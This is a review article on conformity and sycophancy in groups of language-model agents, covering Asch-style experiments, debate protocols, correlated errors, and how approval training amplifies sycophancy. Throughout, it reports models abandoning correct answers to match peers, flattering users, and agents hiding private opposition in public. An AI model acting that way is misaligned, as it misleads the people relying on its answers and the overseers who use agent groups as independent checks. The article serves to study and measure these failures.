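# Conformity and sycophancy in populations of interacting language model agents

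## What conformity and sycophancy mean in a group of agents

A language model agent is a program that runs a large language model (a system trained to continue text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) in a loop, gives it information about its surroundings, and carries out the actions it writes. When many agents share an environment, they read each other's messages, see each other's votes, and often end up agreeing. An agent conforms when it shifts toward what the others say or do. It is sycophantic when it agrees with a particular person or agent in a way that compromises the truth or its task.

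Conformity and sycophancy now matter in practice because people use groups of agents as juries, as simulated publics and as checks on other AI systems. A jury whose members agree too easily is less useful than its size suggests. But agents that never converge cannot keep a common rule or share a budget. It is therefore important to know when agreement keeps a group stable, when it leads the group into error, and how much each member still uses its own judgement.

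### What an agent sees of the others

*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) defines these agents as language models that reason, act and interact. A model alone receives a text (the prompt), writes a continuation and stops. At each turn, the surrounding program assembles a new prompt from the agent's standing instructions, notes from its memory and events since the last turn. The model writes a reply, and the program turns that reply into a message, a vote, a purchase or a change to a file. The result then goes into the prompts of other agents.

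The designer therefore decides what one agent can see of another, which may be whole messages, a tally of votes, or only a shared record such as a price list. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents discuss contested political questions. Each agent wrote a position, a confidence and a few sentences of reasoning, but its neighbours saw only the reasoning. Each agent received its own earlier opinion in the same form, as text from the previous round.

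A language model gives each possible next word a probability that depends on everything in the prompt, including a peer's message that "the answer is B." The message may make B more likely because it contains a good argument. It may also do so because, in the human writing the model learned from, people who have just heard six others say B tend to say B. Reading the message does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, but the message can influence the model for as long as it, or a memory of it, stays in the prompt.

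### Conformity, and two reasons for it

Conformity can be for the better or for the worse. An agent that drops a wrong answer because its peers have the right one has conformed too. The most famous studies of conformity in people are Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which volunteers went along with a majority that misjudged the length of a line. Research on agents borrows heavily from this psychological tradition, and the most useful idea it has taken is a distinction that Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew in 1955. Informational influence means following others because their answers seem to be evidence, while normative influence means following them in order to fit in or avoid a quarrel. For example, a juror might change her vote because she heard a good point about the alibi, which is informational influence, or because she feels pressure from the other eleven jurors, which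 is normative influence.

Normative and informational conformity look the same from outside, so an experiment has to distinguish them. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a vote with no right answer, on whether a meeting of 20 should display a banana or an apple in the room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit, reported that a few colleagues preferred the other, and asked for a vote. The experimenters then changed the prompt one sentence at a time. When the ballot was named instead of secret, four of the six models switched to their colleagues' fruit more often. Naming the ballot adds no information about the fruit, so the difference is a fair measure of normative influence. Five of the six switched more when the vote would also count in a performance review. To test informational influence, the prompt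 said that the colleagues had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, and five models switched more in that case too. The small model Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of these changes.

A separate question is whether a model that votes this way has anything like a motive. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) use the term "emulated stake" to mean that the model acts as though acceptance mattered because it learned from the writing of people to whom it did matter. They also criticize the usual design of conformity experiments, in which the "peers" are lines of text that the experimenter wrote in advance. Because these peers cannot reply, reward or punish, such experiments can show a tendency in one model but not what happens when agents all influence one another at once.

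### Sycophancy and autonomy

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, that is, endorsing a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction or resistance. The definition is limited to inappropriate agreement because a model that confirms a true statement is right to agree. Most of the evidence on sycophancy concerns chatbots and their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did, even where the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

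*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) extends the idea of sycophancy to agents that debate each other. In its definition, a sycophantic debater abandons a correct answer to match another's wrong one, and a sycophantic judge repeats what the more polished-sounding debater says, including its errors. An agent that gives up a correct answer to avoid conflict with five peers is both sycophantic and conformist. But sycophancy doesn't require a majority. For example, a shop agent is sycophantic if it gives one insistent customer an absurd discount.

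In these groups, autonomy is an agent's ability to keep its own judgement and act on it when others disagree or apply pressure. An agent can keep its judgement without acting on it. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, built groups of 20 agents, told 16 of them to oppose a policy privately, checked in private that they did, and then let the group talk. Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of the private opponents raised no opposition in public, even though their private views had not changed.

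These figures need some care because the prompt assigned the private opinions and gave the opponents the goal of fitting in. With that goal and the mention of a hostile majority removed, the range was still 52% to 92%. The scoring also counted neutral remarks as conformity, which seems generous, although a comparison with human ratings suggested that the automatic scorer undercounted conformity by about 12 percentage points.

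### Agreement without influence

Members of a group can behave alike without copying one another. Anagnou and Salge take an example from research on animal norms, in which all the animals of a dry region may gather at one pool because there is nowhere else to drink. Similarly, twenty agents that run on the same model share its training and leanings, so they may agree on most questions before any of them has read the others' answers.

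Mixing models helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

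Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families, with no contact between them, judged how pairs of sentences relate. If k judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation c, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong together, where independent judges would have produced less than one such item. These were sentences on which people themselves often disagree, and the correlation could be lower elsewhere. Still, the result is enough to make a unanimous vote weak evidence that anybody persuaded anybody.

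The remedy is to ask each agent alone as well as in the group. Suppose that 18 of 20 agents in a simulated town vote yes on a tax, which looks like heavy conformity. Suppose also that the same agents answer the same question alone, and that the two sets of answers line up as follows.

| | Yes in the group | No in the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes alone | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| No alone | 4 | 1 | 5 |
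| Total | 18 | 2 | 20 |

Fifteen agents would have voted yes anyway, so most of the agreement comes from similarity. Yet four of the five agents who said no when asked alone switched, so the pull on dissenters may be strong even though the total rose by only three votes. The final vote count shows neither fact. Because models' answers are partly random, one should also ask the five dissenters a second time alone. If one of them then says yes, about one of the four switches was probably due to chance.

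The comparison is simpler on questions with a right answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) count conformity only when a model switches from the answer it gave alone to the same wrong answer its peers gave. By that standard, 12 models conformed in 13.3% of trials on average, and in 6.7% when the prompt asked them to reason step by step.

Discussions that go on for many rounds need a solo control of the same length, because agents' opinions drift even without interaction. Fadel and colleagues paired each of their discussions with a solo run in which the same 25 agents reread only their own earlier replies. They measured the spread of opinion as a variance on a scale from −1 to +1. After ten rounds, it had fallen from 0.573 to 0.324 among the isolated agents, a loss of 44%, and to 0.075 where every agent read every other. Comparing only the opinions before and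 after discussion would therefore overstate its effect, since half of the fall also occurred without it. The other half looks like influence, since groups ended with less spread than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 runs. The groups did not simply converge on the middle, as in 53 runs every agent that still held a position ended on the same side. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest systems.

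Even a solo run is not a perfect control. Nearly all the solo loss came between the first and second rounds, when the prompt also stopped telling agents how strongly to word their assigned view. More generally, an agent in a group reads a longer prompt with a different layout, which alone can change its answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a study of agents in debate, therefore adds controls that separate the effect of the prompt's structure from the effect of what peers wrote. Few experiments include such controls, and a flip in the table above could come from either the prompt's structure or the peers' messages.

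### Why training on approval may produce sycophancy

After learning from a large body of text, most chat models are trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training makes the chat model produce high-scoring answers more often. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants. It also found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched their own views, which suggests that raters' preferences are partly responsible for the sycophancy.

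*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how raters' preferences affect a model's behaviour. In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(s × r), where r is the answer's reward and s is how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, agreeing earns one point more than correcting, and s is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.72, which raises its probability to about 54%. Under the same conditions, a model that agreed only 1% of the time would go to just under 3%. A modest bias in the reward can therefore do much more damage where the model was already unsure than where it almost always corrected the user.

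In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause this behavior, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

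Raters' preference for agreement is weaker than this explanation suggests, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred answer in a pair was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three datasets. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. They also found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question, which requires no training, raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. Approval training is therefore a plausible contributor, but not the only one.

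*The Cost of Consensus* describes deference to other agents as largely a by-product of preference training, though a model that learned to please users will not necessarily defer to other agents. Anagnou and Salge discuss contrary evidence from an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2025), in which models conformed to a majority less after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. For some models the drop was sharp. If that holds generally, conformity to a group may come mostly from the human writing that models first learn from, while sycophancy toward a user comes more from the later stages of training. The two would then need different remedies.

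### Simulated societies, order and collapse

Many of the experiments on these questions take place in simulated worlds, which became popular in 2023 with Smallville, a virtual village by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. Over two simulated days, its 25 agents kept daily routines, gossiped and organised a Valentine's Day party. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, cite this as behaviour that nobody programmed, though Park's team had given one agent the wish to hold a party. In 2024 Project Sid, by the company Altera, put populations of ten to more than a thousand agents into the game Minecraft, where they divided up jobs, voted on taxes and spread a religion. By 2026 runs were approaching a month, as in Emergence World, where agents could vote on their towns' proposals and a bad collective decision had time to do harm.

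Assessing longer runs also requires criteria for how well a society is doing. A simulated society is in order when its agents survive, when they mostly keep the rules they were given or have made, and when institutions such as votes, markets and common funds still function. Collapse is a lasting failure in any of these respects, such as when the agents die off, rule-breaking becomes normal, or the common fund is empty and nobody can refill it. The criteria can conflict, since a town may keep everyone alive by ignoring its own laws. Agreement is not one of the criteria, because a council that passes every proposal unanimously may be running a healthy town or may have stopped examining what it passes.

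## One agent facing a unanimous wrong majority

The simplest way to study conformity is to leave only one member of a group free to choose. Solomon Asch did this with people in 1951. A volunteer joined a group of about seven others, and each person said aloud which of three lines, clearly different in length, matched a fourth. The others secretly worked for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line before the volunteer answered.

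Volunteers repeated the group's wrong answer in about 32% of the rigged rounds. People who judged the lines without such a group were right almost every time, according to *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions* (2018). *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that 30% of the volunteers went wrong in at least half of the rigged rounds and that some never did, though even they often justified themselves without being asked. Three opponents were enough to produce the full effect. When one other person gave the right answer, conformity dropped to about 5.5%.

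The 32% figure is a useful reference point, but conformity rates vary across people and situations. *Asch Meets HRI* (2023) points out that Asch's volunteers were a small sample of young white men, all students in the conservative America of the early 1950s, and that some replications failed. The rate also depends on who gives the wrong answers. In 1990 Dominic Abrams and colleagues repeated the experiment and made group membership conspicuous. Conformity rose to 58% when the wrong answers came from the volunteer's own group, and fell to 8% when they came from another group.

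### From a room to a prompt

Soffer and colleagues first ask a language model a multiple-choice question on its own. If it answers correctly, they ask again in a fresh conversation, with a prompt that lists seven earlier participants who all chose the same wrong letter and tells the model that it is next. They argue that scripting the peers sacrifices little realism, because a model reads other agents only as text anyway. That seems right when the exchange ends with a single reply.

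The solo question checks that the model gives the right answer without the group. The check is imperfect because a model that guesses among three lines will pass a third of the time. If it then copies the group, it has given up a lucky guess rather than a judgement.

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions after one to nine scripted peers, and conformity rose with the number of peers. When the peers of one model, Llama 3 8B, gave random answers instead of a shared one, its accuracy barely fell, so the larger loss with a shared answer came from the peers' agreement rather than the longer prompt.

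*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 reasoning questions that the model answers after six scripted peers. Across five large models, unanimous wrong peers turned 23.5% of right answers into wrong ones. The share rose to 31.3% when the same peers had answered correctly in earlier rounds. The paper also reports a "conformity rate" of 47.2% for peers who had been wrong earlier and were now right. This rate measures distrust, because a model that goes wrong after hearing the right answer has rejected its peers.

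### Six frontier models and a missing word

In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six much stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They wanted a task as easy for a language model as comparing lines is for a person, so they had the models fill in the missing word in each of ten sentences. One sentence is about hikers who make a hard climb for a certain kind of view.

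Each model first filled the blank 100 times. The words that it wrote at least five times counted as its preferred words. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never written, at three distances in meaning (near, medium and far) from its favourite. Next came a multiple-choice question with two of these words and two fillers. The model answered it 100 times alone, then 100 times after seeing the answers of one, two, five or ten "other participants". These participants all gave whichever word of the pair the model had chosen less often when alone. The measure of conformity is

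shift = share choosing the group's word after seeing the group − share choosing it alone

If a model picks a word 20 times out of 100 when asked alone, and 65 times out of 100 after seeing that five participants have all chosen it, its answers have shifted by 45 percentage points. Most earlier studies asked a model each question once and counted how often it switched answers across many questions. Repeating the same question gives a distribution of answers to compare, so an occasional random switch can't be mistaken for influence.

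All six models conformed. When the group backed another of the model's own preferred words, the average shift was 22 points with one participant and 49 with ten. Nearly all of that increase had occurred by five participants. With ten participants, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Answers to individual questions could change much more suddenly. GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" in 100 solo trials, but it chose "spectacular" 9 times after one participant did and 99 times after two did. A larger group sometimes had less influence. On another sentence, the same model switched from "dread" to "anxiety" in 96 trials with five participants but in only 68 with ten. Perhaps ten identical answers look contrived, but the experiment doesn't test this.

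The size of the shift depended heavily on which word the group chose. For words the model had never written, the average shift with ten participants was 30 points when the word was near in meaning to the favourite, 24 at a medium distance, and zero when it was far. For example, ten participants who described a surprisingly good soup as "disgusting" never moved GPT-6 Sol from "delicious". Zero shifts in 100 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, but the pattern held for all ten sentences and all six models.

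This affects how to interpret the 49 points. A view can be both breathtaking and spectacular, so a model that switches between those words hasn't made a mistake. Only the far words resemble Asch's obviously wrong line, and the models stayed independent on those. The study is therefore good evidence that a group can determine which answer a model chooses from those it already finds acceptable, and some evidence that frontier models resist a group that is plainly wrong.

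Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could still lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps. The worry is reasonable, but they did not test it, because every trial began a new conversation. The 49-point average comes from only 36 questions, two of them from Gemini 4 Argon, because some models rarely had a second preferred word.

### Who makes up the majority

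Models do abandon right answers for wrong ones in other settings. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) returned to visual tasks, asking 12 open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters which of two lines, coloured squares or boxes of dots matched a reference. The experimenters kept only images on which a model gave the right answer with a probability of essentially one, then showed it a list of participants who had all chosen the other option. For some models, the probability of the wrong answer rose to nearly one. In most models, it kept rising as the group grew towards ten, but in a few it levelled off at three or four participants, as it did with Asch's volunteers.

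Models also followed participants described as "scientists" or "judges" more than those described as "kids" or "chatbots". They conformed more when the prompt put them in the same group as the others, even if the group was identified only by a letter.

Soffer and colleagues examined such labels in more detail. They ran 12 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. The average conformity rate of 13.3% mentioned earlier comes from trials with seven unlabelled peers. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, conformed in 40.8% of these trials, and without it the average would be about 10.8%.

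The experimenters then added one sentence assigning the model to a group, and put a group label after each peer's name. The groups were Blue and Green in one version, AI assistants and humans in another, and the model's own family and GPT models in a third. The table gives the average over the three versions. An "ally" is a peer who gives the right answer while the other six all give the same wrong answer.

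| | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority from the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Wrong majority from the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The changes in the first column are in the same directions as those Abrams and colleagues found, but much smaller. When their own group was wrong, the figure for people rose from 32% to 58%, and the figure for these models rose from 13.3% to 16.7%. The models' drop for the other group is larger than the rise for their own and has stronger statistical support. The drop was largest when the group labels meant least, with a model in Group Blue following a Green majority in 4.2% of trials.

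Human majorities were the exception. A model that the prompt called an AI assistant followed a wrong AI majority in 17.4% of trials and a wrong human majority in 11.8%, which is not significantly below the 13.3% measured without labels. One possible reason is that training rewards models for taking people seriously, which might also help explain why shop agents give in to human customers. Another possibility is that models already assume unlabelled "participants" are human, so the label adds nothing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

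This seems to contradict the low influence of "chatbots" in the picture experiment, but the prompts differed. Bellina and colleagues did not tell the model in that condition that it was a chatbot too, whereas Soffer and colleagues told the model that some of the participants were AI assistants "like you". "Chatbot" may also suggest a less capable system than "AI assistant" does. Neither experiment is enough to conclude that models generally trust machines more than people, or the reverse.

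Labels that suggest competence or standing can have a stronger effect than group membership. Conformity reached 23.5% when Soffer and colleagues described both the model and a wrong majority as having a safety credential, in a single sentence that nothing else in the prompt confirmed. In the fruit votes of Bito and colleagues, four of six models sided more often with a speaker if the prompt included a record of colleagues supporting that speaker in past meetings. For three models, some of this influence carried over to a stranger in a shirt of the same colour. Someone who controls what an agent reads about its peers can therefore change how much weight the agent gives an answer without changing the arguments for it.

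### Allies who help and allies who backfire

With a single ally, Asch's volunteers almost stopped conforming to the majority. Across the 12 models that Soffer and colleagues tested, an unlabelled ally made no difference on average. Conformity was 13.3% without one and 14.1% with one, but the effect depended on model size.

- In the four models with at least 27 billion parameters, conformity fell from 7.1% to 6.0% with one ally and to 0.3% with four.
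- In the two smallest models it was 27.8% without an ally, 29.2% with one and still 25.2% with two. It fell to 3.5% only with four allies, who outnumber the three remaining wrong peers.

The small models thus behaved roughly as if they were counting votes. An ally influenced them mainly by taking one vote away from the majority, and hardly at all by showing that the question was open to dispute.

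Dissent reduced conformity more in other experiments. Bellina and colleagues found that conformity fell markedly when 20% of the listed answers were right, and almost disappeared when half of them were. Their result comes from a model with 32 billion parameters, so it may simply match the results for the larger models above. They also measured the probability of the wrong answer, which can fall a good deal before the model's most likely answer changes, whereas Soffer and colleagues recorded only the most likely answer. Zhu and colleagues found that even a dissenter with a different wrong answer reduced conformity, most clearly in the models that had conformed most. Since that dissenter didn't supply the right answer, breaking the agreement must have mattered in itself.

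When peers have group labels, an ally who answers correctly can increase conformity to the wrong majority. As the table shows, a right answer from the other group raised conformity to the model's own group from 16.7% to 21.4%. In the version with AI assistants and humans, conformity rose from 17.4% to 20.0% when one human answered correctly alongside six wrong AIs. Perhaps the one different label makes the division between the groups more noticeable, so the model gives it more weight. The strongest backfire came with credentials. When six peers with the safety credential were wrong and one without it was right, models that held the credential followed the six in 35.8% of trials.

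Designers often mix models from different companies in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. If the agents can see which model wrote each answer, they may give a correction less weight because of its source. Removing the model names before the agents read each other's answers would be an easy precaution, though Soffer and colleagues didn't test it with agents that talk to each other.

### When the experiment has a name

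The training data of every large model surely includes descriptions of Asch's experiment and its results, so a model that conforms might be reproducing the behavior it has read about. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this by running the same task with two prompts. One called the task a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, while the other presented it as a routine group task and used no psychological vocabulary. Five scripted peers gave the wrong answer before the model's turn.

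Without the name, conformity on the line task was zero for all three models tested. With the name, it stayed at or near zero for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B but rose to 83.3% for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In some of its conforming replies, gpt-oss-120B gave the right answer and then wrote that it would follow the group.

Bose also replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols, which training data are less likely to contain. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B still conformed in 39.2% of trials, so its conformity was not just recall of a memorised answer about lines. Llama 3.3 70B conformed only when the prompt named the experiment and also described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. With that prompt, it followed the group in 46.2% of trials with lines but 3.8% with the invented symbols, which looks more like recall.

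Bose hesitates to call this recognition because the label contains the word "conformity", which a model might take as a hint about what to do without connecting the task to Asch. Bose proposes a test, not yet run, that would give the task a wrong name, such as that of an experiment on estimating quantities, and check whether the model still follows the group.

### Certainty or recognition

Bose's results are hard to reconcile with the others. The models Bose tested ignored the majority unless the prompt named Asch's experiment, while those that Bellina, Soffer, Rajasekaran and their colleagues tested followed it to varying degrees without any mention of Asch. Perhaps models conform when they recognise the experiment, or perhaps they conform when they are unsure of the answer, and Bose's questions were too easy to make them unsure.

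Recognition of Asch's experiment can't alone account for the conflict. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tell the model only that other participants have answered the question, and Bellina and colleagues likewise mention only earlier participants. Other prompts reveal more. Zhu and colleagues tell the model that it is in an experiment, and Soffer and colleagues mention a study of visual perception in their line task. A model might also recognise Asch's design from a column of identical answers. But in the missing-word task, models followed the group only to words that could pass as answers, even though the column looked the same whether the group chose a near word or a far one. A model playing the part of an Asch volunteer should have followed the group to the far words too, since the experiment is famous for people going along with an obvious mistake.

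Uncertainty predicts conformity better. Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed more on questions where they had initially given their own answer a lower probability. Llama 3 8B tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 across 57 school and university subjects. In the identity study, each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other eleven.

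Llama 3.1 8B allows a more direct comparison because it was tested in two of the conflicting experiments. Soffer and colleagues drew their lines as rows of equals signs, which a model has to compare by length. All five models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, including Llama, followed the wrong majority in more than 32% of trials. Even without peers, models with up to 4 billion parameters got only 48% of the lines right, where guessing would give 33%. In Bose's version, Llama never followed the group on lines when the prompt gave it no personality, even when the experiment was named. One reply Bose quotes gives the length of the correct line as 15 units, so the lengths probably appeared as numbers, which are far easier to compare. This difference in difficulty may explain the conflicting results, but the experiments also differ in the number of peers and other details.

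Bellina and colleagues provide the main evidence against certainty as an explanation for conformity. In their experiment, conformity rose steeply with the difficulty of an image, measured by how similar the two options looked, but did not depend on the model's confidence. However, their measure of confidence is questionable. They used the raw score that a model gives the right option before it converts the scores of all the options into probabilities, and those probabilities depend on the gaps between scores. A model that scores the right option 30 and the wrong one 20 is less certain than one that scores them 25 and 5, although its score for the right option is higher. Difficulty may well have been the better measure of certainty in this experiment.

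The gap also helps to explain how a model with perfect solo answers can give in. With two options and a gap of 7 in favour of the right one, the model is right about 99.9% of the time. Suppose that the peers' answers push the scores 10 points the other way. The gap is now 3 in favour of the wrong option, which the model chooses about 95% of the time. A gap of 20 would have survived the same push with hardly a trace, yet the two models would have looked equally reliable when tested alone. (Research on whole groups uses a related quantity, the majority force, which Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes as how strongly an agent tends to adopt the most popular choice.)

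Consistent answers are therefore a poor guide to certainty. GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" in 100 solo trials, which showed that it strongly preferred the other word, but not that it had ruled "spectacular" out. In Asch's task, preferring one line means ruling out the others, because only one can match. Questions about words, diagnoses or policies often have several defensible answers, and a group may have the most influence on those questions.

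The models probably conform partly by copying the most repeated letter. Zhu and colleagues reduced conformity by replacing the list of identical answers with one sentence saying that everybody had chosen that option, which gave the same information but repeated the letter less. However, copying can't explain why a model follows six or seven identical letters less often when the label after each one says Green instead of Blue, or why ten votes for "disgusting" had no effect.

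Uncertainty does not explain everything. In Bose's experiment, the Llama models had error rates of up to 10% on the invented symbols when alone, yet followed the group in less than 1% of unlabelled trials. More importantly, most of the models in the picture experiment conformed more when the prompt said that others would see their answer, although this gave them no information about which line was longer. The effect reached nearly 20 percentage points for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and was absent for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Together with the named ballots of Bito and colleagues, this result suggests that some models respond to whether others will see their answers as well as to the evidence.

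So certainty, meaning how strongly the model favors its own answer over the group's, explains more of the conflict than recognition does. Bose's result is still a good reason to distrust any experiment that tells a model it is in a conformity study. Varying both the difficulty of the question and the name of the experiment in the same models would be a stronger test, but none of these studies does so.

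### Reasoning first, and the price of resistance

Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers is the simplest defence, and it often works. In the identity study, it halved the rate of conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and made most effects of group labels too small to distinguish from chance, including the harm done by allies from the other group. An ally from the model's own group still helped when the other group was wrong, reducing conformity to 3.9%.

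Reasoning probably reduces conformity because the model's own working becomes part of the text from which it produces the final letter. Without that working, the text just before the answer is a list of other participants' choices. But reasoning protects an answer only if the model acts on it, and in some replies gpt-oss-120B identified the right line and still chose the group's. Reasoning also takes time and money, so operators may switch it off in the large groups where conformity matters most.

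A model that resists its peers will sometimes resist them when they are right. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) measured how often peers misled and corrected four small open-weight models. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six peers and answered again. The models changed 15.6% of their right answers to wrong ones when the peers were divided, and 62.9% when the peers were unanimously wrong. Unanimously right peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

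The paper's title overstates this a little. In its divided group, three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the group was not neutral. Changing to six right peers adds three correct votes, while changing to six wrong peers removes three correct votes and adds five to a single error, which is a much bigger change. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions a model gets wrong at first are likely to be harder. In one of the four models, Mistral 7B, right peers had the larger effect.

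Some of the changes had little to do with the peers' answers. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers on the second attempt. Mistral changed 44.3%, and Qwen2.5 7B changed 7.4%. Counting every change as conformity would therefore overstate conformity far more for some models than for others.

Step-by-step reasoning helped in this experiment only when all the peers were wrong. A second remedy, in which the model reviewed the conversation and revised its answer if necessary, made models less likely to change their answers, whether their peers were right or wrong. Neither remedy helped models tell a correct majority from a wrong one, which is a separate ability from independence. Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when the peers were wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when they were right, so it mostly repeated what it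 was told. Gemma 2 9B abandoned only 18.4% of its right answers, but it corrected only 5.0% of its wrong answers when six peers were right.

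## Agents debating toward a joint answer

In a multi-agent debate, every member is a working model that can persuade the others or give way to them, unlike the majorities in Asch-style experiments, which never change their answers. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the most common debate protocol in 2023.

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers, usually with their reasoning, and answers again. The group repeats this for a few rounds.
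3. The answer that most agents hold at the end becomes the group's answer. In a version by Tian Liang and colleagues, a separate agent acts as judge, reads the debate and decides.

Researchers had two reasons to expect debate to produce better answers than a single agent. First, agents that exchange reasons can catch one another's mistakes. Second, the Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that if voters are each right more often than not and their errors are independent, the majority will be right more often than any one voter.

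Suppose that five agents are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

Now suppose two of the five agents copy a third. Those three always vote alike and form a majority, so the other two votes never affect the result. The group is then right only 70% of the time, though its vote may still be unanimous.

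The 84% comes from voting alone, before the agents read each other's answers. If they then all adopt the initial majority's answer, each agent's accuracy rises to 84%, but the group's accuracy does not change. Debate improves on the vote only if agents sometimes recognise that a minority has the better argument. If they agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, and each is still right 70% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 70%.

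### Peacemakers and troublemakers

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, from September 2025, tests how much damage debates suffer when debaters or judges put harmony ahead of their job.

The study ran five-round debates between two or three agents built on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The questions were 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the validation set of CommonsenseQA, an easier test of everyday reasoning. These are the accuracies on MMLU-Pro, with no instructions about agreeableness and with Qwen as the judge in debates that had one.

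| Team | Best member alone | Debate without a judge | Debate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% | 71.1% |
| Two Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| One of each | 66.5% | 65.8% | 72.3% |
| Three Qwen | 66.5% | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Three Llama | 62.9% | 65.2% | 66.3% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% | 74.2% |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 66.5% | 70.4% | 72.3% |

On CommonsenseQA, the best team gained only about one point over its best member, and pairs without a judge lost 1.3 to 4.5 points. Voting may account for the three-agent teams' seemingly respectable gains, because the study has no control in which three agents vote without talking.

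The main measure of early agreement is the disagreement collapse rate. Among debates where the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, it is the share that failed to end with every agent right. For two Qwen agents on MMLU-Pro, the rate was 62.7% without a judge and 45.8% with one. For three Qwen agents without a judge, it was 31.7%. The name is slightly misleading because a pair still arguing after five rounds also counts as collapsed. A judge always picks a side, so part of the judge's advantage follows from the definition.

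A second measure records how often an agent gives up a correct answer during a disagreement. For a third, GPT-5-mini reads the exchange and rates from 0 to 100 how far an agent echoes the others instead of reasoning for itself. These two measures correlate at 0.90 for debaters, which the paper takes as evidence that sycophancy causes the collapse. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their answers to match others.

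The experimenters set each agent's agreeableness with one of eight system prompts. Level 1, the "troublemaker", tells the agent to put accuracy first even if that means disagreeing. Level 8, the "peacemaker", tells it to please the other agents even at the cost of accuracy. They tried every combination of levels.

- Two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA, against 83.6% with no such prompt. They did worst when both were peacemakers.
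- A Qwen and a Llama agent scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, against 81.0% with no such prompt, and did best when both were troublemakers.
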